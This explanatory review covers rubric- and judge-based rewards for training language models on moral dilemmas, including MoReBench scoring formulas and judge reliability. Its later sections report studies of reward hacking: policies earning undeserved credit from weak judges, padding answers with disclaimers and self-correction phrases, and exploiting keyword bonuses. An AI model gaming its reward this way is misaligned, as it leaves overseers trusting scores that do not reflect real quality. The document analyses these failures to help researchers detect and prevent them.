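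All four language models tested reached at least 81% agreement with the human labels on a sample from the Norm Bank. Mistral 7B rose from 67% to 96% on the commonsense part of ETHICS, but improved less on utilitarianism, from 49% to 60%. The method also reduced social bias. In a test of whether models affirmed the same human rights for different groups of people, its error rate was 4.1%, compared with 12.0% for the base models and 9.9% for their chat versions.

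They also built a reward model this way. The algorithm labelled 4,000 examples, and they trained a first reward model on those. That model labelled the rest of a training set of about 199,000 examples, and they trained the final reward model on the whole set. The final model judged 71.3% to 75.4% of test cases correctly, close to the accuracy of a reward model trained on human labels. A policy trained on the final model's scores won 71.7% of comparisons with a policy trained on the human-supervised reward.

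Alizadeh and colleagues' method addresses the practical objection that good human labels for moral evaluators are expensive and reflect the quirks of a few annotators. It does less to address Talat and colleagues' criticism, because it still counts a label as correct when it matches the crowd's. High accuracy therefore shows that base models already contain the average opinion. Even when labels match, the reasons behind them can differ.

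The method also does not remove inherited values, because it draws its labels from the base model, where Christian and colleagues found the leanings. Labels can be perfectly consistent and still favour freedom over compassion throughout. The clear cases in ETHICS would not reveal this preference, because people with either outlook agree on them. A better test would be to run the algorithm on contested dilemmas, like the wounded soldier, with base models from several families and check whether the resulting labels match.

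## How are rubrics and judges turned into a reward?

A rubric states its standard in writing, whereas classifiers and reward models encode theirs in weights that nobody can read. The rubric lists weighted criteria for one prompt, and a judge, usually a prompted language model, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. A formula then turns these decisions into a reward.

Since each criterion covers one small point, a rubric can reward reasoning about a dilemma without an answer key. For a dilemma about a wounded soldier, one criterion might be that the answer considers the danger the soldier will pose later, whatever it recommends.

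### A thousand dilemmas and 23,018 criteria

Chiu, Lee and colleagues collected 1,000 moral dilemmas for *MoReBench* (2025, accepted at ICLR 2026) and recruited 53 people with training or experience in moral philosophy to write a rubric for each. The model advises a person in 59% of the dilemmas and has to act itself in the rest, for example as a chess tutor whose students have come to depend on its help.

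The rubrics contain 23 criteria on average, and each criterion belongs to one of five dimensions:

| Dimension | What the criteria check | Share of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Whether the answer notices the relevant considerations | 38.6% |
| Logical process | Whether it explains how the considerations weigh against each other | 24.2% |
| Helpful outcome | Whether it makes the options and their consequences clear | 16.1% |
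| Clear process | Whether the reasoning is systematic and well supported | 13.1% |
| Harmless outcome | Whether it avoids illegal or harmful advice | 7.9% |

The experts weighted each criterion from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). About 91% of the weights are positive, so the rubrics mostly describe what a good answer contains, not what it should avoid. A second expert reviewed every rubric.

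In one dilemma, a Himalayan climbing team has a last chance to collect medical data, but Alex, its most reliable climber, shows early signs of altitude sickness. An answer earns 3 points for stating clearly whether the team should go on or turn back, whichever it recommends. It earns another 3 for considering that sickness in the strongest climber could mean the others are in danger. It loses 3 for recommending that the team leave Alex behind with a colleague, and another 3 for claiming that one option is universally correct.

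Some points are easy to earn. A response gets 2 points for identifying Alex as the strongest climber, which does little more than restate the prompt. The experts were told to avoid overlapping criteria, but three criteria here, worth 3 points each, concern the same conflict between research and safety. A couple of sentences about that conflict could earn 9 of the 45 available points.

A smaller set, MoReBench-Theory, has 150 scenarios, 30 for each of five moral theories: Kantian deontology, act utilitarianism, virtue ethics, contractualism and contractarianism. Contractualism bases morality on principles that nobody could reasonably reject, while contractarianism bases it on rules that self-interested bargainers would accept. Here the prompt defines the theory, and the rubric checks whether the reasoning in the answer follows it.

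### From yes or no to a number

Suppose that designers write this rubric for the wounded soldier:

| Weight | Criterion |
|---|---|
| +3 | Explains why it matters that the soldier cannot fight now |
| +2 | Addresses the danger the soldier may pose later |
| +2 | Considers a way to meet that danger without killing |
| +1 | Considers how one would want to be treated in the soldier's place |
| −3 | Recommends killing the soldier |

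The formula that Chiu and colleagues print multiplies each weight p by its own sign, which makes every weight positive. It therefore simplifies to

score = (sum of r × |p|) / (sum of |p|)

where r is +1 or −1 for each criterion. They describe r as the "fulfillment" of the criterion. Taken literally, this would make r equal to +1 when an answer recommends killing the soldier, and the fault would raise the score. For faults to lower the score, r = +1 has to mean that the answer did the desirable thing, which for a negative criterion means avoiding the fault. Chiu and colleagues use the word "satisfied" in this sense when they report results by dimension. Scores then run from −1 to 1, and they need rescaling to match the range of 0 to 100 that the paper describes.

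With this reading, Answer P meets all four positive criteria, avoids the fault and scores 1. Q and S avoid the fault but meet none of the positive criteria, so each scores (3 − 8) / 11 = −0.45, and R scores −1. The GRPO advantages are +1.65 for P, −0.31 for Q and S, and −1.04 for R. Training would make P, the only real argument, more likely and the other three answers less likely, whereas the keyword reward favoured Q.

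A weakness of the formula is that it can give the same score to two answers that recommend opposite actions. Suppose answer T meets the first two criteria and recommends sparing the soldier, while answer U discusses all four considerations carefully but recommends killing him. T satisfies criteria worth 3 + 2 + 3 = 8, and U satisfies criteria worth 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 8. Both miss 3 points, so they tie.

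Zhang, Liu and colleagues, who trained policies on these rubrics in March 2026, used separate denominators instead:

reward = (positive weight met / all positive weight) − (negative weight incurred / all negative weight)

| Formula | Answer T | Answer U |
|---|---|---|
| One denominator | (8 − 3) / 11 = 0.45 | (8 − 3) / 11 = 0.45 |
| Separate denominators | 5/8 − 0/3 = 0.625 | 8/8 − 3/3 = 0 |

Separate denominators make the penalty for faults much larger. Negative criteria carry about 10% of the total weight in MoReBench as a whole, so an answer that commits every listed fault loses about 10% of the scale with one denominator and half with two. But separate denominators can cancel the experts' weights. If a rubric lists only one fault, committing it lowers the score by a full point whether the experts weighted it −1, for a slight flaw, or −3, for a terrible one.

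Chiu and colleagues adapted their formula from HealthBench, a medical benchmark. HealthBench adds up the weights of the criteria an answer meets, including negative weights, and divides by the total of the positive weights. It changes negative results to 0, which hides differences between bad answers, so Chiu and colleagues put all the weights in the denominator. If HealthBench kept negative results, this change would make no difference to GRPO, because the two scores are proportional on any one rubric. T and U also tie under HealthBench's formula, at 0.625.

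### What a criterion leaves to the judge

A judge can easily check whether an answer mentions how the soldier would want to be treated. It is harder to check whether an answer "justifies its conclusion well", because the judge has to decide for itself what counts as a good justification.

*QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from Amazon and Georgia Tech, calls the easier criteria constitutive, meaning that the judge needs only the criterion and the answer. Its example is a criterion requiring the response to explain that water expands when it freezes because of hydrogen bonding. By contrast, a criterion asking for "a scientifically accurate explanation" leaves the judge to decide what is accurate.

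They found that broad questions lead to vague criteria, so they also rewrote the questions. A language model picked one or two key points from stronger models' answers and built a scenario in which the right answer centered on those points. Simpler rewriting had often introduced nonexistent guidelines or documents, and the criteria then mainly tested whether the policy refused to answer. They kept only questions on which the starting policy met 20% to 50% of the criteria, so that answers in the same group would differ in score.

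This works well for questions with a determinate answer, but rewriting a dilemma this way would remove much of what makes it a dilemma. In moral rubrics, criteria that name exact points are reliable but miss good arguments that nobody listed. Criteria about the quality of an argument can cover any line of reasoning, but then the score depends on the judge's own moral sense.

### Reading the judge's probabilities

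A yes-or-no decision hides how sure the judge was. In the experiment that Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, a program ignored the judge's written verdict and read the probabilities behind it. The judge, a frozen copy of the model they were training, received the dilemma, a set of ethical criteria and the answer. The program then compared how probable the judge considered "YES" and "NO" as its reply:

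log-odds = log P(YES) − log P(NO)

If these are the only two replies, the rewards were:

- +2.5 for log-odds of 1.0 or more, which means at least a 73% probability of YES
- −1.0 for log-odds of −0.5 or less, which means at most a 38% probability of YES
- −0.5 for anything in between

The thresholds discard most of the detail in the probabilities. For example, if three answers get YES probabilities of 72%, 74% and 99%, their rewards are −0.5, 2.5 and 2.5, and their advantages are −1.41, +0.71 and +0.71. With the raw log-odds as the reward, the advantages would be −0.74, −0.68 and +1.41. The middle answer is barely better than the worst one, but the thresholds make it more likely, while the raw log-odds would make it less likely. The thresholds also have a benefit. Once an answer passes 73%, raising its probability further adds no reward, which limits how much reward the policy can get from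 answers that merely appeal to the judge.

A different model, GPT-4.1, graded the open answers after training. On moral prompts like those in training, the policy trained with GRPO reached 75.4% accuracy, compared with 62.2% for Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, an untrained model of the same size. The improvement was much smaller on prompts that Wang and colleagues had constructed differently, from 58.1% to 62.7%. They then added a term that pulled the average reward on open dilemmas towards the average on related questions that a rule could check. This raised accuracy to 85.5% on prompts like those in training and 80.7% on the others.

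### One standard for every prompt

A judge can also grade answers against a general specification of how a model should behave, rather than a rubric for a single prompt. Wang and colleagues used a judge that compared each answer with ten short safety policies on subjects such as fraud, self-harm and extremism. An answer counted as safe only if the judge was confident that it was safe under most of the policies and found no violations. A safe answer received a reward of 1.25, or 2.5 if it was also constructive, for example by suggesting a legal alternative. An unsafe answer received −1.

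Designers can combine a general standard with rubrics. Zhang, Feng and colleagues used this reward:

reward = 0.3 × (share of general criteria met) + 0.7 × (share of prompt-specific criteria met)

The general criteria covered safety, factual accuracy and formatting. In a test on a shopping assistant, training on general criteria alone gave a helpfulness score of 58.7, and training on specific criteria alone gave 67.6. But the specific criteria also led the assistant to repeat recommendations and invent product numbers. Adding the general criteria largely fixed these problems without lowering the score (67.8).

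A general standard could help with moral questions in much the same way, by catching faults that a rubric's writer did not think to list. It cannot cover the considerations specific to one dilemma, and high marks on the specific criteria can outweigh a failure to meet it. An answer that meets every specific criterion but violates the whole general standard scores 0.70, while one that meets the general standard and half of the specific criteria scores 0.65. Applying the general standard first, as a filter, would prevent this.

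### Can the judge be trusted to tick the boxes?

Chiu and colleagues checked the judges on 100 dilemmas. Three language models each answered the dilemmas in essays of about 500 words, and two experts independently marked every criterion as met or not. The experts' agreement was 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers then compared 7,176 of a judge's decisions with labels drawn at random from one expert or the other.

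They calculated a macro-F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for criteria that were met and criteria that were not. They did this separately for each of the three models and for the two roles, adviser and agent, and reported the lowest result. GPT-5 scored highest, at 77.5. GPT-oss-120b, a model with downloadable weights, scored 76.3 and cost $1.91 to run, compared with $156.12 for GPT-5, so they used it for the benchmark.

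The best judge scores up to ten points lower than one expert would against another, since a kappa of 0.75 corresponds to a macro-F1 of 87.5 if two people mark criteria as met equally often. The judge may also do worse on the benchmark itself, which mainly grades thinking traces. These are the notes a model writes before its final answer, and they are usually less orderly than an essay written on request.

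### Do the rubrics favour one side?

For 30 of the dilemmas, Chiu and colleagues asked experts to write arguments of low, medium and high quality for a randomly assigned conclusion. Rubric scores differed significantly between the levels, so they reflect large differences in quality. A second group of experts wrote high-quality arguments for the opposite conclusions. The two high-quality sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.56). Chiu and colleagues concluded that the rubrics do not favour one line of reasoning over another.

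The test is too small to rule out a sizeable difference. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 0.09 in favour of the second group to about 0.05 in favour of the first.

The random assignment is a bigger problem than the sample size. If the rubric for the climbing team gave 0.2 more to arguments for turning back, and each of the other 29 rubrics favoured one side just as strongly, the two groups' averages would still be nearly equal, because each group would have argued for the favoured side in about half of the dilemmas. Similar averages therefore don't show that any single rubric is neutral, which is what matters in training because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt.

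Researchers could also use the same 60 arguments to compare the gap between the two opposing arguments' scores in each dilemma with the gap between the scores of two experts who argue for the same side. If the gap is larger for opposing arguments, some of the rubrics favor one side.

Some criteria may deliberately specify a definite answer. The experts' instructions allowed this mainly in dilemmas where the AI has to act, or where all reasonable arguments lead to one conclusion. In those cases the rubric includes something like an action-level reward.

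### Why longer answers score higher

An answer that covers more ground has more chances to meet a criterion, and with so few negative criteria it risks little by adding another paragraph. Chiu and colleagues therefore also report a length-corrected score:

corrected score = score × 1,000 / average length in characters

After the correction for length, a model that scores 0.6 with answers of 3,000 characters drops to 0.2, while one that scores 0.4 with 1,000 characters stays at 0.4. Before the correction, a small or mid-sized model led each of the five model families tested. Afterwards, the largest model led in four of them. The paper's explanation is that large models can leave more of their reasoning unwritten, whereas smaller ones have to spell it out, which gives the judge more rubric criteria to mark as met.

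An experiment by Zhang, Feng and colleagues also suggests that length matters. They trained two versions of a model on mathematics, one with a penalty for length and one without, and tested both on MoReBench. Neither version had any moral training. The version without the penalty wrote extremely long chains of thought and scored 53.0, while the version with the penalty scored 48.7.

The length correction suits comparisons between models, but it would make a bad reward for single answers. A 200-character answer that scores 0.2 would be corrected to 1.0 and would beat a thorough 1,000-character answer that scores 0.9. Where scores can be negative, the correction would also reward padding, since stretching a bad answer from 1,000 to 10,000 characters would raise its corrected score from −0.4 to −0.04. Designers who want concise answers could instead subtract a small penalty from the score of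 any answer above a set length.

### Training a policy on moral rubrics

*MoReBench: Evaluating AI Moral Reasoning* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026), an article for the data company Scale AI, proposes using the rubrics to train models' reasoning as well as test it. It also notes that the experts came mostly from Western countries, so a model trained on these rubrics would learn what mostly Western philosophers consider relevant.

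Zhang, Liu and colleagues used the rubrics in this way for a different purpose, to find out whether moral training needs special methods that keep a policy's answers varied.

Having GPT-5 check about 23 criteria for every answer would have been slow and expensive, so they trained a small judge to imitate it. They collected answers in different styles and with different stances from several language models, had GPT-5 grade them against the rubrics, and fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on those grades. The small judge agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time on the public part of MoReBench and 69% of the time on the theory part. If these figures refer to single criteria, the small judge would differ from GPT-5 on about three of 23 criteria on the public part and about seven on the theory part, in addition to GPT-5's own disagreements with the experts.

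They then trained two policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, with five methods. PPO and GRPO are the standard ones. REINFORCE++ standardises rewards over a whole batch of prompts instead of one group. DAPO changes GRPO in several ways, including skipping groups where all the answers get the same reward. These four methods push the policy towards the highest reward. FlowRL instead trains it to produce answers in proportion to their rewards, so that it can keep giving several kinds of good answer.

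| Method | Qwen, public | Llama, public | Qwen, theory | Llama, theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Every method raised the scores, and DAPO raised them most. FlowRL came second in three of the four columns and beat GRPO in all of them, so the evidence against diversity comes largely from DAPO. Since DAPO and FlowRL differ in more than their treatment of diversity, the comparison does not show how much that treatment contributed.

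### The same judge at both ends

The same judge appears to have supplied both the rewards and these scores. A later version of the study for an ICML 2026 workshop, *Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment*, describes "a shared training and evaluation pipeline enabled by a distilled local judge". The table therefore shows that training raised the proxy reward, as it did for the moral classifiers of Dognin and colleagues, but not whether GPT-5 or a philosopher would find the answers better.

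There are reasons to doubt that they would see the whole improvement. The highest scores came on the theory part, where the small judge was least reliable. The reward formula also doesn't correct for length, so some of the rise may come from longer answers. Policies can also exploit rubrics and judges in other ways, and a score from the judge they were trained on would not reveal this.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen3-235B to grade answers during training and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to grade them on MoReBench afterwards. They trained a 32-billion-parameter policy on ordinary instructions, without moral dilemmas, and its MoReBench score rose from 50.7 to 56.6. Rubric training on the original, unrewritten questions gave a score of 53.1. Each figure comes from one run, and the six-point gain is not much larger than the difference a length penalty made in the mathematics experiment.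 Still, it is better evidence of improvement than a larger gain in Qwen's grades would be, because the policy was not trained on Claude's grades.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues could settle the question for their own policies fairly easily by having GPT-5 grade a sample of answers from before and after training, and asking a few experts to read some of them without knowing which were which.

### Six answers and one compromise

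Zhang, Liu and colleagues examined diversity by taking 500 high-scoring answers to each of several questions and mapping them by meaning with an embedding model. In the six cases they show, solutions to mathematics problems formed several clusters, while moral answers gathered around one.

They also compared six answers to one dilemma, two each from policies trained with DAPO, REINFORCE++ and FlowRL. In the dilemma, a fashion blogger has received an unreleased dress from a brand that offers career opportunities in return for a positive review. The dress is poor, and the blogger can praise it anyway or expose its flaws.

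All six answers analyse the situation, list the pros and cons of both options and reach much the same compromise, which is to publish an honest but constructive review and contact the brand privately. Even FlowRL, which is meant to preserve variety, led to this advice. None of the six argues that a blogger who accepted such a deal should simply return the dress, or that readers deserve a blunt warning.

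In March, Zhang, Liu and colleagues took the map as direct confirmation that good moral answers cluster around a limited set of ethically appropriate frameworks. The workshop version is more careful, tying the clustering to "current rubric-grounded rewards" and adding that the results do not make diversity unimportant.

### Morality or the rubric?

Morality itself could make the answers alike. Praising a bad dress deceives readers for personal gain, so people with very different moral outlooks would advise against it. Many everyday dilemmas also have a sensible compromise that thoughtful people find, given time. Mathematics may allow more variety, since a problem can often be solved by either algebra or geometry for full marks.

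But the rubrics would produce some clustering even if morality did not. The experts' instructions called for criteria that most good answers would meet, whatever their line of argument. This is a sensible way to be fair to different views, but an answer then earns most of its points for considerations it shares with other answers, and nothing extra for an original argument. The climbing rubric also takes away 3 points for claiming that one option is universally correct, which puts a writer with a strict principle at a disadvantage. Training on such rubrics therefore encourages a policy to list the considerations on both sides and recommend something moderate.

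The high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions scored about equally on average, which complicates this explanation because at least some of the rubrics must allow disagreement. Another possible reason the policies converged is that reinforcement learning makes an already common kind of answer more common. If a base model usually suggests a compromise, and compromises score as well as anything else, the reward does not favor alternatives.

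The map may also make the answers look more alike than they are. Embedding models often place a statement close to its opposite, so two answers about the same blogger and dress could be placed in the same cluster while giving opposite advice. The six written answers about the blogger and the dress do agree, but this is only one dilemma, and a fairly easy one.

Researchers could separate these explanations by scoring one large set of answers to the same dilemma with several rubrics, each written by an expert who holds a different moral theory. If the high-scoring answers fall in the same place under every rubric, the agreement probably comes from the dilemma or the models that wrote the answers. If their place changes with the rubric, the agreement comes from the rubric. MoReBench-Theory already has rubrics for five theories, but each scenario has a rubric for only one of them, so experts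 would have to write the other four.

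## How do policies exploit rubrics and judges?

The controlled experiments on this question concern medicine, science and instruction following, so their lessons for moral rubrics are inferences. They suggest that a judge may credit criteria that an answer does not meet. Even when the judge applies every criterion correctly, answers may get worse in ways that the rubric does not mention.

### A weak judge and a strong one

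Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied both problems at Scale AI in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. In each subject they trained the policy twice, changing only the judge. The weak judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and the strong judge was GPT-oss-120b, the model that graded MoReBench.

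A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers against the same rubrics. The panel's grades were never used in the reward, so the policy could not learn from them to exploit the panel's mistakes.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers collected the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. From these they calculated

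exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all new credits)

Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 3, 2 and 1. If the whole panel rejects the criterion with weight 3 and nobody rejects the others, the rate is 3/6 = 50%. If any panel member accepts that criterion, the rate is 0.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
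| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% |
| Exploitation rate, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |

A share like this can rise because wrong credits become more common or because few deserved ones are left to gain. Both happened under the weak judge. The number of wrong credits grew, and the panel's reward for the medical policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36. The weak judge's reward kept climbing, so developers who watched only that reward would have thought the policy was still improving.

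HealthBench, which was not used in training, shows a similar turning point. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate also rose by about 25 points for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

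The strong judge's remaining errors are harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues treat the exploitation rate as a lower bound, because they count a credit as exploitation only if every panel member rejects it. But on a separate set of answers, GPT-oss-120b agreed with human experts about as well as each panel member did. Some of the 15–21% may therefore be the panel's mistakes.

### Three kinds of undeserved credit

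For each of the 53,447 wrong credits, GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence explaining how the judge had gone wrong, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into types. The criteria and answers below are invented moral examples of the three types:

| Error | Share | Criterion | Answer that gets credit by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a criterion counts as the whole | 36.0% | Names the danger the soldier may pose later and proposes a way to meet it without killing | "He may well attack us once he recovers." |
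| Implied content counts as stated | 34.6% | Explains why it matters that the soldier cannot fight now | "I won't shoot a wounded man." |
| A related idea counts as the required one | 29.4% | Argues that killing the soldier would treat him merely as a means | "Killing him would be cruel." |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. This suggests that the errors come more from grading against a rubric than from one model's weaknesses, although a single classifier sorted all of them, which may explain some of the similarity.

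The grading prompt instructed the judge to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part, but this was not enough. Designers could instead split the first criterion in the table into two, so that the judge grades each part separately.

Deciding whether to credit implied content is harder in moral reasoning. If the criterion were "applies the categorical imperative", a judge that refused all credit for implied content would give Answer P nothing for its last sentence, which comes close to that principle without naming it. The same judge would give P credit for "considers how one would want to be treated in the soldier's place", because P does so explicitly. A criterion that describes the thought instead of naming the theory therefore lets a judge be strict without penalising plain language.

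### Cheaper judges and exact checks

Developers use weak judges partly because strong ones are expensive. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for a cheaper judge for science questions. They gave Qwen3-1.7B a question, an answer and one criterion. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activations at the last token to predict whether GPT-4o would mark the criterion as met. They used the probe's prediction instead of the model's own verdict.

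A probe of the small model's internal signals agreed with GPT-4o far better than the model's written verdicts did, with a macro-F1 of 0.84 compared with 0.44. Comparing the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" gave 0.45. Used as a reward, the probe raised a policy's score from 0.232 to 0.643. The written verdicts of an eight-billion-parameter judge raised it to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as much judging time.

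GPT-4o both labelled the probe's training data and scored the finished policies, so part of the probe-trained policy's lead may come from imitating GPT-4o more closely. In a blind comparison, people preferred the probe-trained policy to the untrained one on 72 of 100 questions. This shows a real improvement but does not compare the two judges. The experiment also did not measure exploitation.

A judge's agreement with another model on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to how well it will train a policy. A probe built on the eight-billion-parameter model agreed with GPT-4o slightly better (0.86) but trained a much worse policy (0.506). Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave too many answers nearly full marks, leaving GRPO little difference to learn from.

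Another approach is to score criteria with a program instead of the judge's opinion wherever possible. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained a model on questions about images. For criteria with an exact answer, such as a time or an option letter, a language model extracts the value from the response and a program compares it with the correct one. The extracting model does not see the correct value, so it cannot copy it by mistake. In the team's audits, these measures significantly reduced undeserved credit. In a moral rubric, a program could check which option an answer recommends, but it could check very little of the reasoning.

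### Correct grading, worse answers

A better judge does not solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong judge and compared its answers with the untrained policy's. When the panel graded with the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models compared the answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. Their average ratings, from 1 to 7, were:

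| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly reward what an answer includes. Across 500 rubrics, 90.2% of the total weight went to criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style, and only 8.6% went to criteria that check for errors or unwanted content. A rubric's writer can list the facts that a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer could mislead or ramble.

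During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The policy met far more of the criteria that reward an answer for including something (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the others. The largest rise was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a policy can add one to almost any medical answer. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the criteria that reward including something tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed. The policy seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims.

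These are correlations, and nobody has yet trained a policy on the same rubrics with a different balance. When grading without a rubric, the models were also instructed to rate conciseness separately and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer, which made them more likely to prefer the untrained policy. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but a different prompt might have produced a smaller gap.

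### Would moral rubrics reward padding too?

MoReBench's rubrics are similarly imbalanced, with about 91% of their weights positive. Suppose an answer about the wounded soldier lists 20 considerations, including the four in the rubric from the previous section, and then refuses to kill. It earns full marks, as P does, and scores higher than a short, careful argument that leaves out only the one-point question of how one would want to be treated.

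Two differences make it uncertain how far the medical result carries over. First, about a quarter of MoReBench's criteria concern how the considerations weigh against each other, and a careful judge should not credit a bare list for that. Second, padding a medical answer sometimes adds false claims, whereas padding a moral answer more often adds trivial considerations. An answer that gives the cost of bandages as much space as the soldier's life may contain no false statement and still be badly reasoned. A check for factual errors would not detect this, so a test on moral answers would need readers who compare whole arguments without the rubric.

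Mahmoud and colleagues propose adding criteria for specific faults, changing the weights and updating rubrics during training, but did not test these remedies. In the soldier's case, designers could deduct two points from an answer that treats trivial and grave considerations alike, but the score would then depend more on the judge's own moral sense.

Yu and colleagues changed how the criteria combine by marking some as essential. An answer that fails any essential criterion gets a reward of 0, however many others it meets. Under this rule, an answer that never explains why the soldier's helplessness matters could not make up for the omission with 19 other considerations. But a padded answer that includes the explanation would still get full marks.

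### Rewarding steps instead of whole answers

A policy can also pad its answers by visibly checking its work. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found this in mathematics in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*. On a set of competition problems, the model used 0.9 self-correction phrases per answer before training and 25.4 after training with an ordinary rubric reward.

The team blamed this partly on giving one reward to the whole answer. In a sample of 1,000 solutions, 18.2% of the steps were wrong in solutions that reached the right final answer, and 49.9% were right in solutions that didn't. A single reward reinforces or discourages all of a solution's steps together. In the new method, the judge assigns each criterion to one numbered step, and a program compares that step's score with the scores for the same step in the other answers. This comparison affects only that step's tokens,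 and the whole answer still gets a separate reward for its final result.

Self-correction phrases fell to 14.8 per answer, and average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 69.0% to 72.5%. A step that gains undeserved credit still becomes more likely, so the paper goes too far in arguing that a policy can no longer inflate its advantage by gaming the rubric. The phrase count also remained many times the untrained model's, which suggests that the incentive remained too.

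The method would be harder to apply to moral dilemmas, which often have no correct final answer on which to base the separate reward. The comparison also relies on the second steps of different answers serving much the same purpose. One answer may begin with the soldier's helplessness and another with the danger to comrades, so comparing their second steps would be a poor way to tell which is better reasoned. Designers could match steps by topic instead, but the judge would then have another decision to make.

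### What happens when a judge rewards one word?

In ordinary training, a judge's biases are hard to separate from its good judgment. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added known biases to a judge. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses the reward

reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

A judge applies the rubric and gives each answer a clean score from 0 to 1. The bonus is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The researchers recorded the two parts separately, so they could see whether a rising reward came from better answers or from the bonus.

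One of the features the bonus favoured was a particular word or phrase, "empower" in instruction-following tasks and "feel free" in medical tasks. This is the closest controlled test of a keyword reward like An and Du's, which adds points for listed moral words.

Suppose four answers have clean scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, and only the worst contains "empower". If a bonus for that word raises its reward to 0.9, the advantages change from +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41 to +0.58, −0.96, −0.96 and +1.35, so training reinforces the worst answer most.

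The policy, Qwen3-4B, learned to use the rewarded word in both subjects. The total reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, the untrained policy scored 31.7. Training without a bonus raised this to 33.3, but training with the bonus for "empower" lowered it to 27.3. The bonus also did harm in medicine, where the policy's HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to only 44.4, compared with 47.4 when trained without the bonus.

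Moral keywords might do less damage because they are more relevant to the task than "empower" is. An and Du could have tested this by having an independent judge rate the reasoning throughout training and comparing its ratings with the keyword reward. If the reward had risen while the ratings stayed flat, the policy would have been learning to use the keywords without reasoning any better.

### How soon hacking starts and how fast it spreads

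Wang and colleagues also tried bonuses for a friendly closing tone, for self-praise and for a rigid three-part format. They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which the average bonus had grown past a threshold and enough of the highest-scoring answers contained the rewarded feature. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most common step as the onset.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Range |
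|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "Empower" | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |
| Medicine | Friendly tone | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| Medicine | "Feel free" | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |

The policy did not learn to exploit the tone bonus in the instruction tasks or the format bonus in medicine, probably because those features were too rare there for it to find.

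A bias's discoverability is how soon a policy finds it. The researchers link this to the odds ratio, which measures how strongly the feature is associated with good answers early in training. If 20% of good answers and 10% of poor ones contain a word, the odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and 0.1/0.9 = 0.11, and the ratio is 2.25. A ratio of 1 means no association. Within each subject, features with higher ratios led to earlier hacking. Rewarding good answers also reinforces the features that accompany them, so the policy soon uses those features more often.

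The pattern is suggestive at best, since each subject has only three features, and it does not hold across subjects. "Empower" had the highest ratio, but hacking began earlier for "feel free" and the friendly tone. How often a feature appears at the start probably matters too.

If the pattern is real, it is a problem for keyword rewards. Designers choose moral keywords that they expect to accompany good moral reasoning, and that association would help a policy discover the shortcut early. Many answers to moral questions also contain such words from the start of training, so the policy would not need to find them by chance.

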